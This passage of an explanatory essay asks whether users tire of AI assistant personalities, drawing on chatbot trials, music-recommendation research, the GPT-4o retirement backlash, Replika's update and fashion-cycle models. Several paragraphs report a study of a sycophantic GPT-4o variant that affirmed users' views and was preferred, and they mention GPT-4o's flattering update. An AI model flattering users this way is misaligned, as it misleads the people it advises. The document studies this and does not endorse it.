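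In the UK trial, emotional conversations seemed to lose their appeal faster than policy debates. In the first session, people who discussed emotional matters found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who debated policy. That advantage shrank by 0.22 points per session, which would leave emotional conversations about 1.6 points behind by the twentieth. The ratings did cross over here, but the comparison was between subjects of conversation, not personalities. Emotional conversations' helpfulness ratings also fell by 0.28 points per session relative to policy debates. This may be because someone who keeps raising the same worry has already heard most of the chatbot's advice, while each policy debate can be about something new.

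But a chatbot for emotional support can also keep its appeal. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), 19 people used a companion called PAIR for 14 days, averaging four sessions a day. PAIR asks about an event in the user's day, acknowledges the emotion and suggests something to do about it. Its average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 out of 7 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. A second paper on the same deployment, *PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), reports no reliable change in ratings of warmth and understanding, so usefulness and manner didn't change together, as in the UK trial.

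There were also some signs of fatigue. Six of the 19 participants said that PAIR's suggestions seemed to come from a fixed pool, and one began to share less after getting repetitive advice. Participants' messages became 4.3% shorter each day, a total drop of about 44% by the last day. Some people had deliberately learned to be brief, so boredom isn't the only explanation. PAIR also kept notes on each user and adapted to them, so the assistant that people rated in the second week differed slightly from the one they had met in the first.

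Agreement may keep its appeal longer than friendliness does. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 US adults, some of whom used no AI. The rest had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with one of three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One version affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them, but all three had the same instructions about tone. People consistently found the affirming version more helpful and felt better after talking to it. They felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, while other ratings stayed flat or slipped slightly.

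That growing sense of being understood conflicts with the UK trial, where it declined. The chatbots used different models, and the questions were different. People may also get used to jokes and displays of emotion faster than to hearing that they are right. If so, tiring of a chatbot's personality wouldn't protect users from flattery, because the appeal of flattery would wear off last.

### Who stays to give a rating

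Nearly all of these participants were paid to keep going. In the UK trial they received £12 an hour and a bonus for each completed week. PAIR's users could earn up to $80, depending on how many days they completed. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) paid $110 to people who completed 21 days of either chatting with Replika or playing word games. When people are paid to continue, steady use is very weak evidence of enjoyment. One advantage of payment, though, is that bored participants stay long enough to report their boredom.

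Outside a trial, users who get bored of a chatbot can leave, which can make it look better liked over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of companion chatbots and found that those who interacted most intensively at the start were more likely to be using one at follow-up (odds ratio 1.95). Suppose that 60 users rate a chatbot at 80 and 40 rate it at 50, for an average of 68. If half of the second group leaves and everyone else's rating falls by 3 points, the average rises to 69.5, even though every remaining user likes the chatbot less. To find out whether people are tiring of a model, a developer has to follow the same users over time, including those who stop using it.

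Dropout can't explain the rise in closeness that Akbulut and colleagues found, although they analysed only people who finished all five days. Of the 1,107 people who started, 108 left early. Closeness rose by about 0.6 points among those who finished, so the leavers' ratings would have had to fall by more than 5 points each to cancel the rise, and the average rating was only about 4.2. In the PAIR study, 5 of the 24 people recruited withdrew. A fall of about 0.8 points among those five would have cancelled the rise in helpfulness, and people who give up on a chatbot could easily lower their ratings by that much. The PAIR increase is therefore much weaker evidence.

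### Better models may take longer to become boring

An older study, published in 2021, found a more general decline. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University had 118 people, mostly students, hold seven conversations over three weeks with the chatbot Mitsuku. They found that social attraction, intimacy, empathy and the quality of the interaction declined as the conversations went on. Mitsuku relied on hand-written rules, so people probably reached the limits of its conversation quickly. They may have tired of its lack of ability more than of its personality.

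Today's assistants are far more capable, which probably slows the decline, but this can't fully explain why the studies differ. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study showed little sign of tiring of GPT-4o, which was released in the same year as the Llama model in the UK trial. Differences in ability also can't explain why people came to like the warm versions of Llama less and the cool ones more, since all five versions were the same model with different values of λ.

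Users might still tire of a weaker model faster, for instance if it makes the same kind of joke every day. A model with a wider range of humour could stay enjoyable for longer without any change to its personality. Memory alone doesn't seem to have this effect. In the UK trial, people could tell when the chatbot remembered them, but they didn't find it more engaging or likeable.

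## Do people who tire of something want something new?

The UK trial couldn't show what bored users would choose instead. Better evidence comes from recommender systems, which services such as Spotify and YouTube use to suggest what to play or watch next. These services record what each person chose, in order, often for years. Researchers can use these records to tell whether someone who stopped playing a band went on to new music, returned to an old favourite or left the service. A survey would rely on people's memories and predictions, and would miss anyone who had already left. But the records don't measure enjoyment, so researchers have to infer boredom from what people do.

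### People often repeat what they have just chosen

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, studied visits to places, clicks on businesses in Google Maps, Wikipedia reading and up to 10,000 YouTube views per person. They tried to predict which of their earlier choices people would repeat. How recently a person had chosen something was the most useful predictor, and how often they had chosen it also helped.

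In one of their models, each past choice has a weight w(k), where k is how many choices ago it was. When someone repeats an item, the chance that they pick a particular one is that item's share of the total weight. Suppose that w(k) = 1/k, and that someone has watched video A once and then video B twice. B's weight is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and A's is 1/3, so if the person repeats a video, there is an 82% chance that it will be B.

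The prediction would be the opposite if people quickly became satiated. Satiation is a drop in enjoyment caused by recent repetition, and the enjoyment returns after a break. Anderson and colleagues found "no evidence of satiation in our data". Some people may still have gotten bored but repeated themselves for practical reasons. For example, someone planning a dinner may click on the same restaurant five times in a day.

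Radio stations, by contrast, were less likely to play a song again soon after playing it, according to playlists from hundreds of US stations. A station chooses for a large audience and probably spaces out its hits to avoid annoying anyone, while people choosing for themselves are happy to repeat things sooner. A developer that sets one personality for everybody is also choosing for a large audience, and it too might assume that people want more change than they would choose for themselves.

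### Later they tire of it, and later still they come back

Researchers find more signs of boredom when they follow one listener and one band at a time. Kapoor (2014), in *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention*, studied up to a year of listening by each of 957 users of the music site Last.fm, leaving out songs that had probably started automatically. Kapoor estimated how likely people were to stop listening to a band after a given time, and to return to it after a given time away. For comparison, Kapoor simulated listeners who had the same favourites as the real ones but never got bored.

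At first, the real listeners were less likely than the simulated ones to leave a band, but they became more likely to leave as they kept listening. Many who left came back almost at once. Those who stayed away longer went through a period when they were less likely to return. Their chance of returning then rose again, though it stayed below the level in most of the simulations. So people can repeat their latest choices and still get bored of them later.

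The rise in the chance of leaving is fairly good evidence of boredom, because a mixture of different listeners would produce the opposite pattern. If some people drop every band within a day and others never do, the chance of leaving falls once the first group has gone. But there are other possible explanations for the rise, such as that some listeners may have run out of songs by the band.

In *Just in Time Recommendations*, Kapoor, Subbian and colleagues (2015) developed a way to predict when people will want to hear a song again. The version in Kapoor's thesis treats a listener as either keen on a song and playing it at short intervals, or bored with it and leaving long gaps. The model uses past gaps to estimate which state the listener is in. Of every ten familiar songs it recommended for a session, listeners played about 1.6, compared with 1.3 for a method that favoured recent songs.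 The relative improvement was largest for songs people returned to after a break.

Long gaps don't prove boredom, however. People often play a song less and less before they abandon it, which looks like growing boredom. Benson, Kumar and Tomkins (2016), in *Modeling User Consumption Sequences*, reproduced this pattern with a model that contains no boredom. The pattern can appear simply because researchers are looking back at items that people ended up abandoning. Similarly, anyone who studies only gamblers who went broke will find a run of losses before the end, even if every bet was fair. A developer who sees that users chatted less and less before leaving should therefore be slow to conclude that the personality bored them.

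Designers of recommender systems still find it useful to plan for boredom. Kaminka (2026) describes algorithms that learn how long each user needs between repeats of each item. Repeating whatever worked last time soon bores users, but they usually accept the same suggestion again if enough time has passed.

### Something new, or something old that feels fresh again

If bored people return to old favourites, they may want a break more than novelty. Users whose boredom with a personality wears off could push a developer to bring it back, so the assistant's personality would cycle across versions. Users who always want something they have never tried would instead push the developer towards a new personality with each version.

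Kapoor found that only 23% of plays on Last.fm were of new songs. According to the model, only about 23% of the plays of familiar songs were of songs the listener was currently keen on, and the rest were of songs the listener had lost interest in and was coming back to.

Kapoor also measured people's appetite for novelty by counting the bands in each session that they had played no more than once in the previous few weeks. These made up between 43% and 46% of the total on Last.fm and on a second music service. This is much higher than 23% partly because it includes bands that people had once liked and then forgotten, which may feel new to them but aren't.

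People were somewhat more adventurous when they were bored. Kapoor first predicted how much novelty people would choose from how varied their usual music was. Adding two measures of boredom reduced the typical prediction error by about 10% on Last.fm and 4% on the other service. One of the measures made no reliable difference, and the data can't prove that boredom caused the exploring. Still, this is some of the most direct evidence that people who tire of what they have look for something else.

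The amount of novelty people chose also varied widely between people and from one session to the next. In *i like to explore sometimes*, Kapoor, Kumar and colleagues (2015) therefore criticise systems that ignore how much novelty each user wants. Changing an assistant's default personality for everyone also ignores these differences.

### Varied listeners stay with Spotify

In *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020) examined about 70 billion plays by more than 100 million users. They scored each person's listening by how much the songs differed in style, then looked at who was still using the service a year later.

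People with varied tastes were much more likely to stay. Among very active subscribers, the share who left was 7 percentage points below the overall average for those with the most varied listening and 3 points above it for those with the narrowest. Free users with varied tastes were also more likely to start paying. Among the most active free users, the share who did so was 35 points higher for those with the most varied listening than for those with the narrowest.

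The researchers didn't assign anyone to listen more widely, so their results don't show that giving people more variety keeps them loyal. They point out that people who love music may both listen widely and keep their subscriptions. Variety is also different from novelty, because someone can play the same mixture of jazz, opera and punk for ten years.

A taste for variety seems to be a fairly stable trait. People's scores in one month correlated at 0.72 with their scores the next month and at 0.56 with their scores a year later. Those whose listening did become more varied mostly did so by choosing more music themselves and relying less on Spotify's recommendations. If assistants' users are similar, the ones who most want a change will be good at finding it without the developer's help.

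People who tire of something may also be choosy about what kind of change they get. Even those who like variety don't necessarily welcome whatever is popular. In a one-week experiment with 540,000 free users, Anderson and colleagues chose songs for some people to match their tastes, and for others by popularity. Matching raised the number of songs played by 26% among people with narrow tastes and by 10% among people with broad ones.

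### Choosing variety and enjoying it less

Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999), in *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*, found that people often switched to options they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. This is novelty-seeking in the strict sense of choosing something because it is new or different, apart from its other merits.

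Three of the researchers' studies pointed to memory as the reason. Looking back, people rated varied sequences more highly than sequences of only favourites, although they had enjoyed the varied ones less at the time. The researchers found no evidence for another possible reason, that a mediocre song makes the favourite sound better afterwards.

In *A Variety of Effects*, Brown and Feinberg (2004) reanalysed the data and found that variety did more for enjoyment at the time than the original analysis had suggested. They agreed that people remember varied sequences favourably, but proposed that these memories may reflect real enjoyment. So it's uncertain how much enjoyment people give up for variety.

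The difference between experience and memory affects what an assistant's developer learns from its users. People might say in a survey that they had a better year because the assistant's personality kept changing, even though they gave lower ratings to the individual conversations. The developer would keep changing the personality if it followed the survey, but not if it followed the ratings.

### A model of boredom and recovery

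*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) gives a mathematical model of satiation that shows when switching is worthwhile. In a "bandit" problem, named after slot machines, someone repeatedly picks one of several options. The options "rebound" because their appeal recovers when nobody picks them.

Each option has a base value b, which is how enjoyable it is when fresh, and a level of satiation s, which starts at 0. Leaving out random noise, the rules are:

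enjoyment = b − λs

new s = γ(s + 1) if the person has just used the option, or γs if not

The decay factor γ is the share of satiation that carries over to the next session, and the penalty λ is how much each unit of satiation reduces enjoyment. In the adaptation-level rule, enjoyment depends on how something compares with what a person is used to.

In this invented example, personality A has a base value of 10 and personality B has a base value of 8. The decay factor is 0.5 and the penalty is 4.

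| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.13 | 6 |
| Alternate A and B | 10 (A) | 8 (B) | 9 (A) | 7 (B) | 8.75 (A) | 6.75 (B) | 7.67 on average |

If the user always uses A, its satiation rises towards 1, so enjoyment settles at 10 − 4 = 6. If the user alternates between A and B, each personality's satiation falls while the other is in use, and settles at one third by the start of its next session. A then gives 8.67 and B gives 6.67, an average of 7.67.

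Alternating is better even though B is worse than A, and it would still beat constant use of A if B's base value were only 5. But replacing A with B permanently would be a mistake. The user would enjoy the first session with B more than another session with A (8 against 6), but the next three would be worth 6, 5 and 4.5, and the value would keep falling toward 4. The user needs a break from A and then a return to it.

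Liu and colleagues also proved that if all the options have the same base value, decay and penalty, the best plan is to rotate through them. A person can do this without planning, by always choosing whatever would be most enjoyable now. So people can cycle perfectly through the options without any taste for novelty. When the options differ, though, choosing the most enjoyable one each time can be a mistake, because it's sometimes better to rest a favourite for longer. Preference data has the same limitation, since it captures only what someone prefers now.

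A developer can't change the default after every session, and longer periods between changes make alternation less valuable. The same formula gives these long-run averages:

| Sessions before each change | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average enjoyment | 7.67 | 7.40 | 6.76 | 5.99 | 5.80 |

After eight sessions with each personality, users would be slightly worse off than if they had kept A all along. In this example, boredom builds so quickly that users spend most of each period tired of the current personality.

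Suppose boredom fades more slowly, with a decay factor of 0.98, so that satiation takes about 34 sessions to fall by half. Suppose also that the penalty is small enough that constant use of A still settles at 6. Changing the default every 60 sessions would then give a higher average, about 6.8. A cycle of releases could therefore please users, but only if they tire of a personality and recover from it over months. The UK trial suggests that the appeal of warmth fades over weeks, but nobody took a long break from the warm chatbot and then returned to it, so the speed of recovery is unknown.

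### How well does this apply to assistants?

People could tire of an assistant's default personality sooner than they tire of a song, because the personality accompanies every task, from fixing a spreadsheet to planning a funeral. A song is one of millions, and a listener can skip it in a second. On the other hand, most people listen to a song for its own sake but usually open an assistant to get something done, so the personality may be more like a radio presenter's voice than like the music.

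Users can also get variety without a change to the default. They can bring the assistant a new topic, ask it to be funnier, or choose another style in the settings. They can switch when they are bored and switch back when the boredom has passed, which in the model is much better than waiting for a new release. These options also suit people who tire of different things, since no single new default could satisfy them all.

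However, users might tire of an assistant at about the same time, because millions of them get a new release on the same day. Most songs have no such common starting date. Users' boredom would still spread out over time, because some people use the assistant hourly and others once a fortnight, and newcomers keep arriving. The developer would see users tire together most clearly if they were similar and releases were far apart.

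So far, little evidence suggests that users want other personalities. ChatGPT's optional Nerdy style accounted for only a small share of its responses. But this is weak evidence, because Nerdy was only one of the available styles and many people never open the settings.

The order in which each person chooses styles would be more informative. Someone who simply dislikes the default should switch once and stay with the new style. Someone who has tired of a style should leave it and return after a break, while someone who wants novelty should keep picking styles they haven't tried.

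Bored users can move to a rival assistant too. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers and other users access to models from many companies, most groups of a model's new users shrank quickly in 2025. But about 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among people who started later.

This pattern reflects models' abilities more than users' boredom. A model that was the first to do a difficult job well tended to keep its early users, even when newer models appeared. By late 2025, programming accounted for more than half of the text models processed on OpenRouter. Someone who has built software around a model has good reasons not to replace it, and may never encounter its personality. OpenRouter's records are therefore weak evidence of how ordinary ChatGPT users would behave.

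Some groups of DeepSeek users shrank and then grew again as people came back, in one group about three months after they had started using the models. Role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two thirds of the use of DeepSeek's models on OpenRouter, and a model's manner matters more in those activities than in programming. Users who tired of a model and later regained their taste for it would produce this pattern of leaving and returning. But the returning users may instead have tried the alternatives and decided that DeepSeek was better or cheaper.

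## Why do some users fight to keep an old personality?

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o. If users had a general appetite for new personalities, many should have welcomed the change.

### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o surprised users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) described it as the biggest single complaint when OpenAI's staff answered questions on Reddit. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI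 is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

Some of the early anger had little to do with personality. The system that chose which model would answer each question broke down just after the launch, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its conversational style and warmth. It had since used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found GPT-4o's successor cold.

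People have mourned models other than GPT-4o, an unusual model that had a reputation for pleasing people and whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Shortly before GPT-5 launched, a group in San Francisco held a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. One mourner said in a eulogy that "maybe everything I am" came from listening to the model.

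### What the campaigners wanted

Lai and a second researcher read 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. More than half the posts fitted none of the study's ten categories, so the 27% figure understates how common attachment was among people who gave a reason. Of the posts that did fit a category, about two thirds expressed attachment.

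The proportion also depends on whose posts researchers collect. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined 150 posts from 8 and 9 August and found attachment in 58 of 74 Japanese posts but only 29 of 76 English ones.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the campaign for eight months and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. An AI model sorted the posts by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship with GPT-4o, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies. Another 28% argued that no other model could adequately replace it. A human coder agreed only moderately with the AI sorting on some categories, so small differences between these figures mean little.

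Many campaigners also objected to how OpenAI had treated them. In Wu's data, 46% of the posts that made a demand wanted the company to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, slightly more than the 42% that asked for access to GPT-4o. Lai found that 16 of the 31 posts that described the change as forced or imposed also appealed to users' rights, compared with about 15% of the other posts. The 31 posts were no more likely than the others to express grief. Some of these users might have enjoyed GPT-5 if they had been free to try it and go back to GPT-4o.

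### When Replika's companions changed

A similar protest had followed a change to the companion app Replika. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's maker to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Seven weeks later, the company let people who had joined before February restore the original version.

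*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The proportion of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points, but it fell by 4 points around a different Replika update that June. Users were therefore reacting to this particular change, not to updates in general.

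De Freitas and colleagues attribute the reaction to what they call identity discontinuity, the feeling that a companion is no longer the same one. The real update also removed a feature that people had paid for, so the researchers tested the idea with imagined updates. They asked 320 users of AI companions how much they would mourn if an update made their companion cold. The average answer was 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for an update that changed nothing. When the company offered a way back to the old version, the difference between the cold companion and the unchanged one shrank from 42 points to 23.

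In a second experiment, users expected to mourn slightly more after an update that improved their companion's understanding of language (21 points) than after one that changed nothing (14). This difference may only reflect suspicion. In the first experiment, mourning rose by about the same amount when nothing had changed but the company offered a way back to the old version, perhaps because the offer made people wonder what was different. In the second experiment, expected mourning rose to 40 when the improved companion could also be in love with 600 other users.

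In another of their experiments, people saw coldness as a bigger break in a companion's identity than the loss of its facial expressions. So a developer could probably make small changes in manner without causing grief. But these participants all used companion apps and were predicting how they would feel. Most people who use an assistant for spreadsheets or recipes would presumably grieve less.

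Later research found similar reactions elsewhere. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites a study of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found that Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress and grief immediately afterward. It also cites later work by De Freitas and colleagues on the launch of GPT-5.

### Five reasons to resist a change

People might resist a new personality for several reasons:

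- **Attachment** is a bond with one particular companion, which an equally good replacement doesn't satisfy.
- **Habit** makes the old model easier to use, because people have learned how to phrase requests and what to expect.
- **Loss aversion** is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size.
- **Status quo bias** is a preference for leaving things as they are, even when changing them would cost little.
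- **Dislike of imposed change** is familiar from redesigned websites and apps, where people resent losing control and having to relearn what they knew.

These reasons lead to different predictions:

| Reason | Who objects most | What happens over time | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | People who use the assistant for company | Grief can last for months | Getting the same model back |
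| Habit | People with well-practised routines | Fades as they learn new ones | Notice and time to adjust |
| Loss aversion | People who valued what the new model lacks | Fades, and people start to defend the new model | Keeping the old qualities |
| Status quo bias | Few people, once the default has changed | Most stay with the new default | Leaving the default alone |
| Dislike of imposed change | People who had no say | Peaks early and often passes | A choice of when to switch |

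Loss aversion can make people reject a model that is better overall. Suppose a new model is 5 points more capable than the old one but 3 points less warm, and losses count twice as much as gains. A newcomer would prefer the new model by 2 points. For someone used to the old one, switching is worth 5 − (2 × 3) = −1, so they would rather stay. But once they are used to the new model, going back would be worth 3 − (2 × 5) = −7. Loss aversion therefore delays a change of personality but also makes it harder to reverse.

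Status quo bias makes people reluctant to leave an old model, but once the default has changed, it can work in the developer's favour by keeping them with the replacement. After August 2025, subscribers who wanted GPT-4o had to select it, while everyone who did nothing got GPT-5.

The evidence supports several of these reasons at once. Attachment best explains why people wrote of losing a friend, and habit explains the complaints about disrupted work. The appeals to users' rights suggest that people disliked having a change imposed on them. Some may simply have thought GPT-5 was worse. Campaigners called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic, although *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which set out to measure such claims, states a different conclusion in its title.

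### Does the resistance pass?

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) analysed 668,000 Reddit posts about AI systems. After the launch of GPT-5, the share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive posts fell by 3.5. After GPT-5.1 followed in November, complaints about removed features and unreliability fell sharply, though users showed more relief than enthusiasm. People may have got used to the change, as they often do with redesigned software. But OpenAI had also made the model warmer and given GPT-4o back to subscribers, so the recovery doesn't show that users would have adjusted without those changes.

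New models don't always provoke a backlash. Around the release of Claude 4, negative posts fell by 10.5 points and positive ones rose by 5.3. Much of the praise was for Claude Code, a programming tool that became widely available at the same time, so the shift isn't good evidence that users like new personalities.

The #keep4o campaign lasted longer than complaints about redesigned software usually do. In Wu's data, posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026, six months after its first removal. Paying subscribers had been able to use it in the meantime, so this was a second loss for them. They had also had newer models available for those six months, but still didn't want to give up GPT-4o.

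Users may grow attached to a new companion within weeks and still consider it easier to replace than their own. Hwang and colleagues gave users of companion apps a plain new chatbot. Its ratings fell further behind those of the users' own companions in the second week, then began to catch up. By the fourth week, users felt nearly as attached to it as to their own companion, and the remaining difference of 0.24 points on a seven-point scale could be due to chance. But they still scored it 0.81 points lower on questions such as whether it was irreplaceable. They also expected to miss it less, by 0.64 points, and that difference had hardly changed since the first week.

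A new personality can therefore become good company within a month without replacing the old one. Because of the early dip, a developer who measures reactions only in the second week would overestimate how much users will dislike a new personality later. But people who had actually lost a companion might react differently.

People can also come to prefer whatever they have been using. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI to study 981 people who talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. The preference for AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people told to discuss personal topics, but didn't rise among those told to discuss impersonal ones.

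A month of daily use made people more willing to return to AI, whereas a simple appetite for novelty would have made them less willing. But the study compared AI with humans, not one AI personality with another. Someone could come to prefer ChatGPT to a friend for advice and still want ChatGPT to change its tone. The effect might also help a new model replace an old one, because people who use GPT-5 every day would start to prefer it.

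The same paper gives a reason to let people choose. In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they wanted to talk to a human or an AI, then assigned them a partner at random. People who got the AI enjoyed the conversation more if they had asked for it, although the AI's replies to both groups scored equally on an automated rating of empathy. Those who had wanted a human may simply have liked AI less. Even so, the result shows that people can enjoy the same behaviour more when they have chosen it.

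### How many users did the protesters represent?

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% suggests that only a small share of users wanted GPT-4o by the end, but that is 100,000 people for every 100 million users, far more than the 6,270 accounts in Wu's data. Those accounts posted about ten times each on average, so there were far fewer people protesting than posts.

The figure probably also understates how many users preferred GPT-4o. People on the free version couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Some subscribers might have used it weekly instead of daily, and others may have cancelled after the first removal or never looked for the setting. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model even if the user had selected GPT-4o, which made GPT-4o less useful to the people most likely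 to be attached to it.

The other 99.9% may have used GPT-5.2 because it was the default and OpenAI's newer model, not because they wanted a new personality. A better measure of preference would be to offer all users two equally capable models side by side, one with the old personality and one with a new one, with neither preselected.

### Tired of a personality but unwilling to lose it

The same person can tire of a personality and still fight to keep it. In the UK trial, 23% of participants came to like their chatbot less while wanting it more. The adaptation rule can produce the same combination, because the more used to a quality users are, the less they enjoy it and the worse they feel when it goes. Suppose a user has had an assistant with a warmth of 10 for so long that their reference level is also 10. The warmth now gives them a pleasure of 10 − 10 = 0. If the developer replaces it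 with an assistant that has no warmth, their pleasure falls to 0 − 10 = −10.

With the earlier adaptation rate of 0.3, the loss then fades to −7, −4.9 and −3.43 over the next three periods. If the warmth returned one period later, the reference level would have fallen to 2.4, so the user would get a pleasure of 7.6 from warmth that had given them none before it was removed. They would then begin to tire of it again.

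Users can also be bored with a personality without wanting it gone for good. Someone tired of a favourite restaurant may eat elsewhere for a month but would still be upset if it closed. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, users lost the option of going back to it, an option they may have valued even if they seldom used it.

Reddit posts about OpenAI's models are weak evidence that enthusiasm can fade before a protest. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that negative posts rose steadily and positive ones declined during the 14 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Boredom could explain this, but so could disappointment with a model that no longer seems impressive. Different people may also have written the early and late posts. To find out whether bored users resist a model's replacement, a developer would need ratings from the same people before and after the change, and a record of who tried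 to switch back.

The protests also led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o and then to give later models more of the warmth that users missed. After an assistant's personality changes, users' attachment to the old one can therefore bring it partly back, even if nobody has tired of the new one.

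## How do fashions cycle, and do the same conditions hold for assistants?

Some of GPT-4o's warmth came back because users missed it. Old styles of clothing come back too, and sociologists and economists have been explaining why for more than a century. Most of their explanations don't depend on people getting bored.

### Imitation and distinction

The best-known explanation of why fashions cycle comes from the German sociologist Simmel (1904). In *Fashion*, he argued that people want both to belong to a group, which they do by imitating its members, and to stand out from everyone else. A fashion satisfies both wishes only while some people have adopted it and others haven't, so it loses its appeal as it spreads. In his account, the upper classes take up a style, the classes below copy it, and the upper classes then drop it for another.

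A fashion forms only when people wish both to fit in and to stand out. Men in Florence around 1390 are said to have had no ruling fashion because each dressed in his own way. The nobles of Venice had none because the law made them all wear black. An assistant's default personality resembles the Venetian case, since everyone gets the same one. If each user picked a style in private, the result would be closer to Florence.

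Simmel also mentioned a "desire for change and contrast" and thought that people in restless times need new impressions for their own sake. So the theory included a taste for novelty from the start, though most later models left it out.

Not every fashion begins at the top of society. *The Hunt Opinion Model*, a simulation based on Simmel's theory, acknowledges that the theory doesn't fit blue jeans, which became popular in the mid-20th century partly as a celebration of working people. *Fashion and art cycles are driven by counter-dominance signals of elite competition* (2019) tested several theories against data on the popularity of musical styles. Random copying couldn't produce the cycles in the data, but three other theories could, so a cycle alone doesn't show what caused it. Further tests favoured the theory that outsiders challenge an elite with a contrasting style.

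### A fashion cycle with a company in it

In *Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (1993), the economist Wolfgang Pesendorfer turned the idea of distinction into a mathematical model. The model includes a designer who decides when to release something new, which makes it the closest match to a developer releasing new versions of an assistant. The *American Economic Review* published a version of the paper in 1995.

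The population consists of "high types" and "low types", who differ in something nobody can see directly, such as education or social skill. Everyone would like to meet high types, and high types gain the most from doing so. In each period, people who own the current design meet other owners, and people without it meet each other. The design therefore works as an entry ticket, as the hostile commentary *Fashion Cycles in Economics* (Coelho, Klein and McClure, 2004) puts it.

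Creating a design has a fixed cost, but each copy costs nothing to make. The designer begins with a price that only high types will pay. Once they have all bought the design, the designer can earn more from it only by cutting the price until low types buy it too. Each low type who buys it makes the design less valuable.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, 20 of 100 people are high types. Meeting a high type is worth 10 to another high type and 5 to a low type, and meeting a low type is worth nothing. Buyers pay once and think only about the current period.

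| Period | Price | New buyers | High types among owners | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 high types | 100% | 200 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 20 low types | 50% | 50 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 40 low types | 25% | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 20 low types | 20% | 20 |

In period 2, half of the owners are high types, so a low type will pay up to half of 5. By the end of period 4, nobody is left to sell to. The designer can then advertise a new design and persuade the high types to move to it together. They will pay 10 again, because anyone who stays with the old design will meet only low types.

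The more a new design costs, the longer the designer should wait before replacing it. If a design costs 180, replacing it every period earns 200 − 180 = 20 per period. Replacing it every two periods earns an average of 35 per period, every three earns 40, and every four earns 35, so the best cycle lasts three periods. If a design costs 140, the designer should replace it every period. If it costs 250, the best cycle lasts four periods.

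Buyers in Pesendorfer's full model look ahead, but the sequence is the same. The price falls, the design spreads, and a new design appears once enough people own the old one. The quality of the design never changes. In the example, only its owners differ between period 1 and period 4. Pesendorfer gives conditions under which a ban on fashion would make every consumer better off.

The car industry provides some evidence that costs affect the length of a cycle. *Fashion, Styling, and the Within-Season Decline in Automobile Prices*, which examined US prices from 1954 to 1989, suggests that manufacturers made major model changes less often as those changes became more expensive. Competition doesn't necessarily speed up the cycle. In some outcomes of Pesendorfer's model with rival designers, fashions changed less often than under a monopoly.

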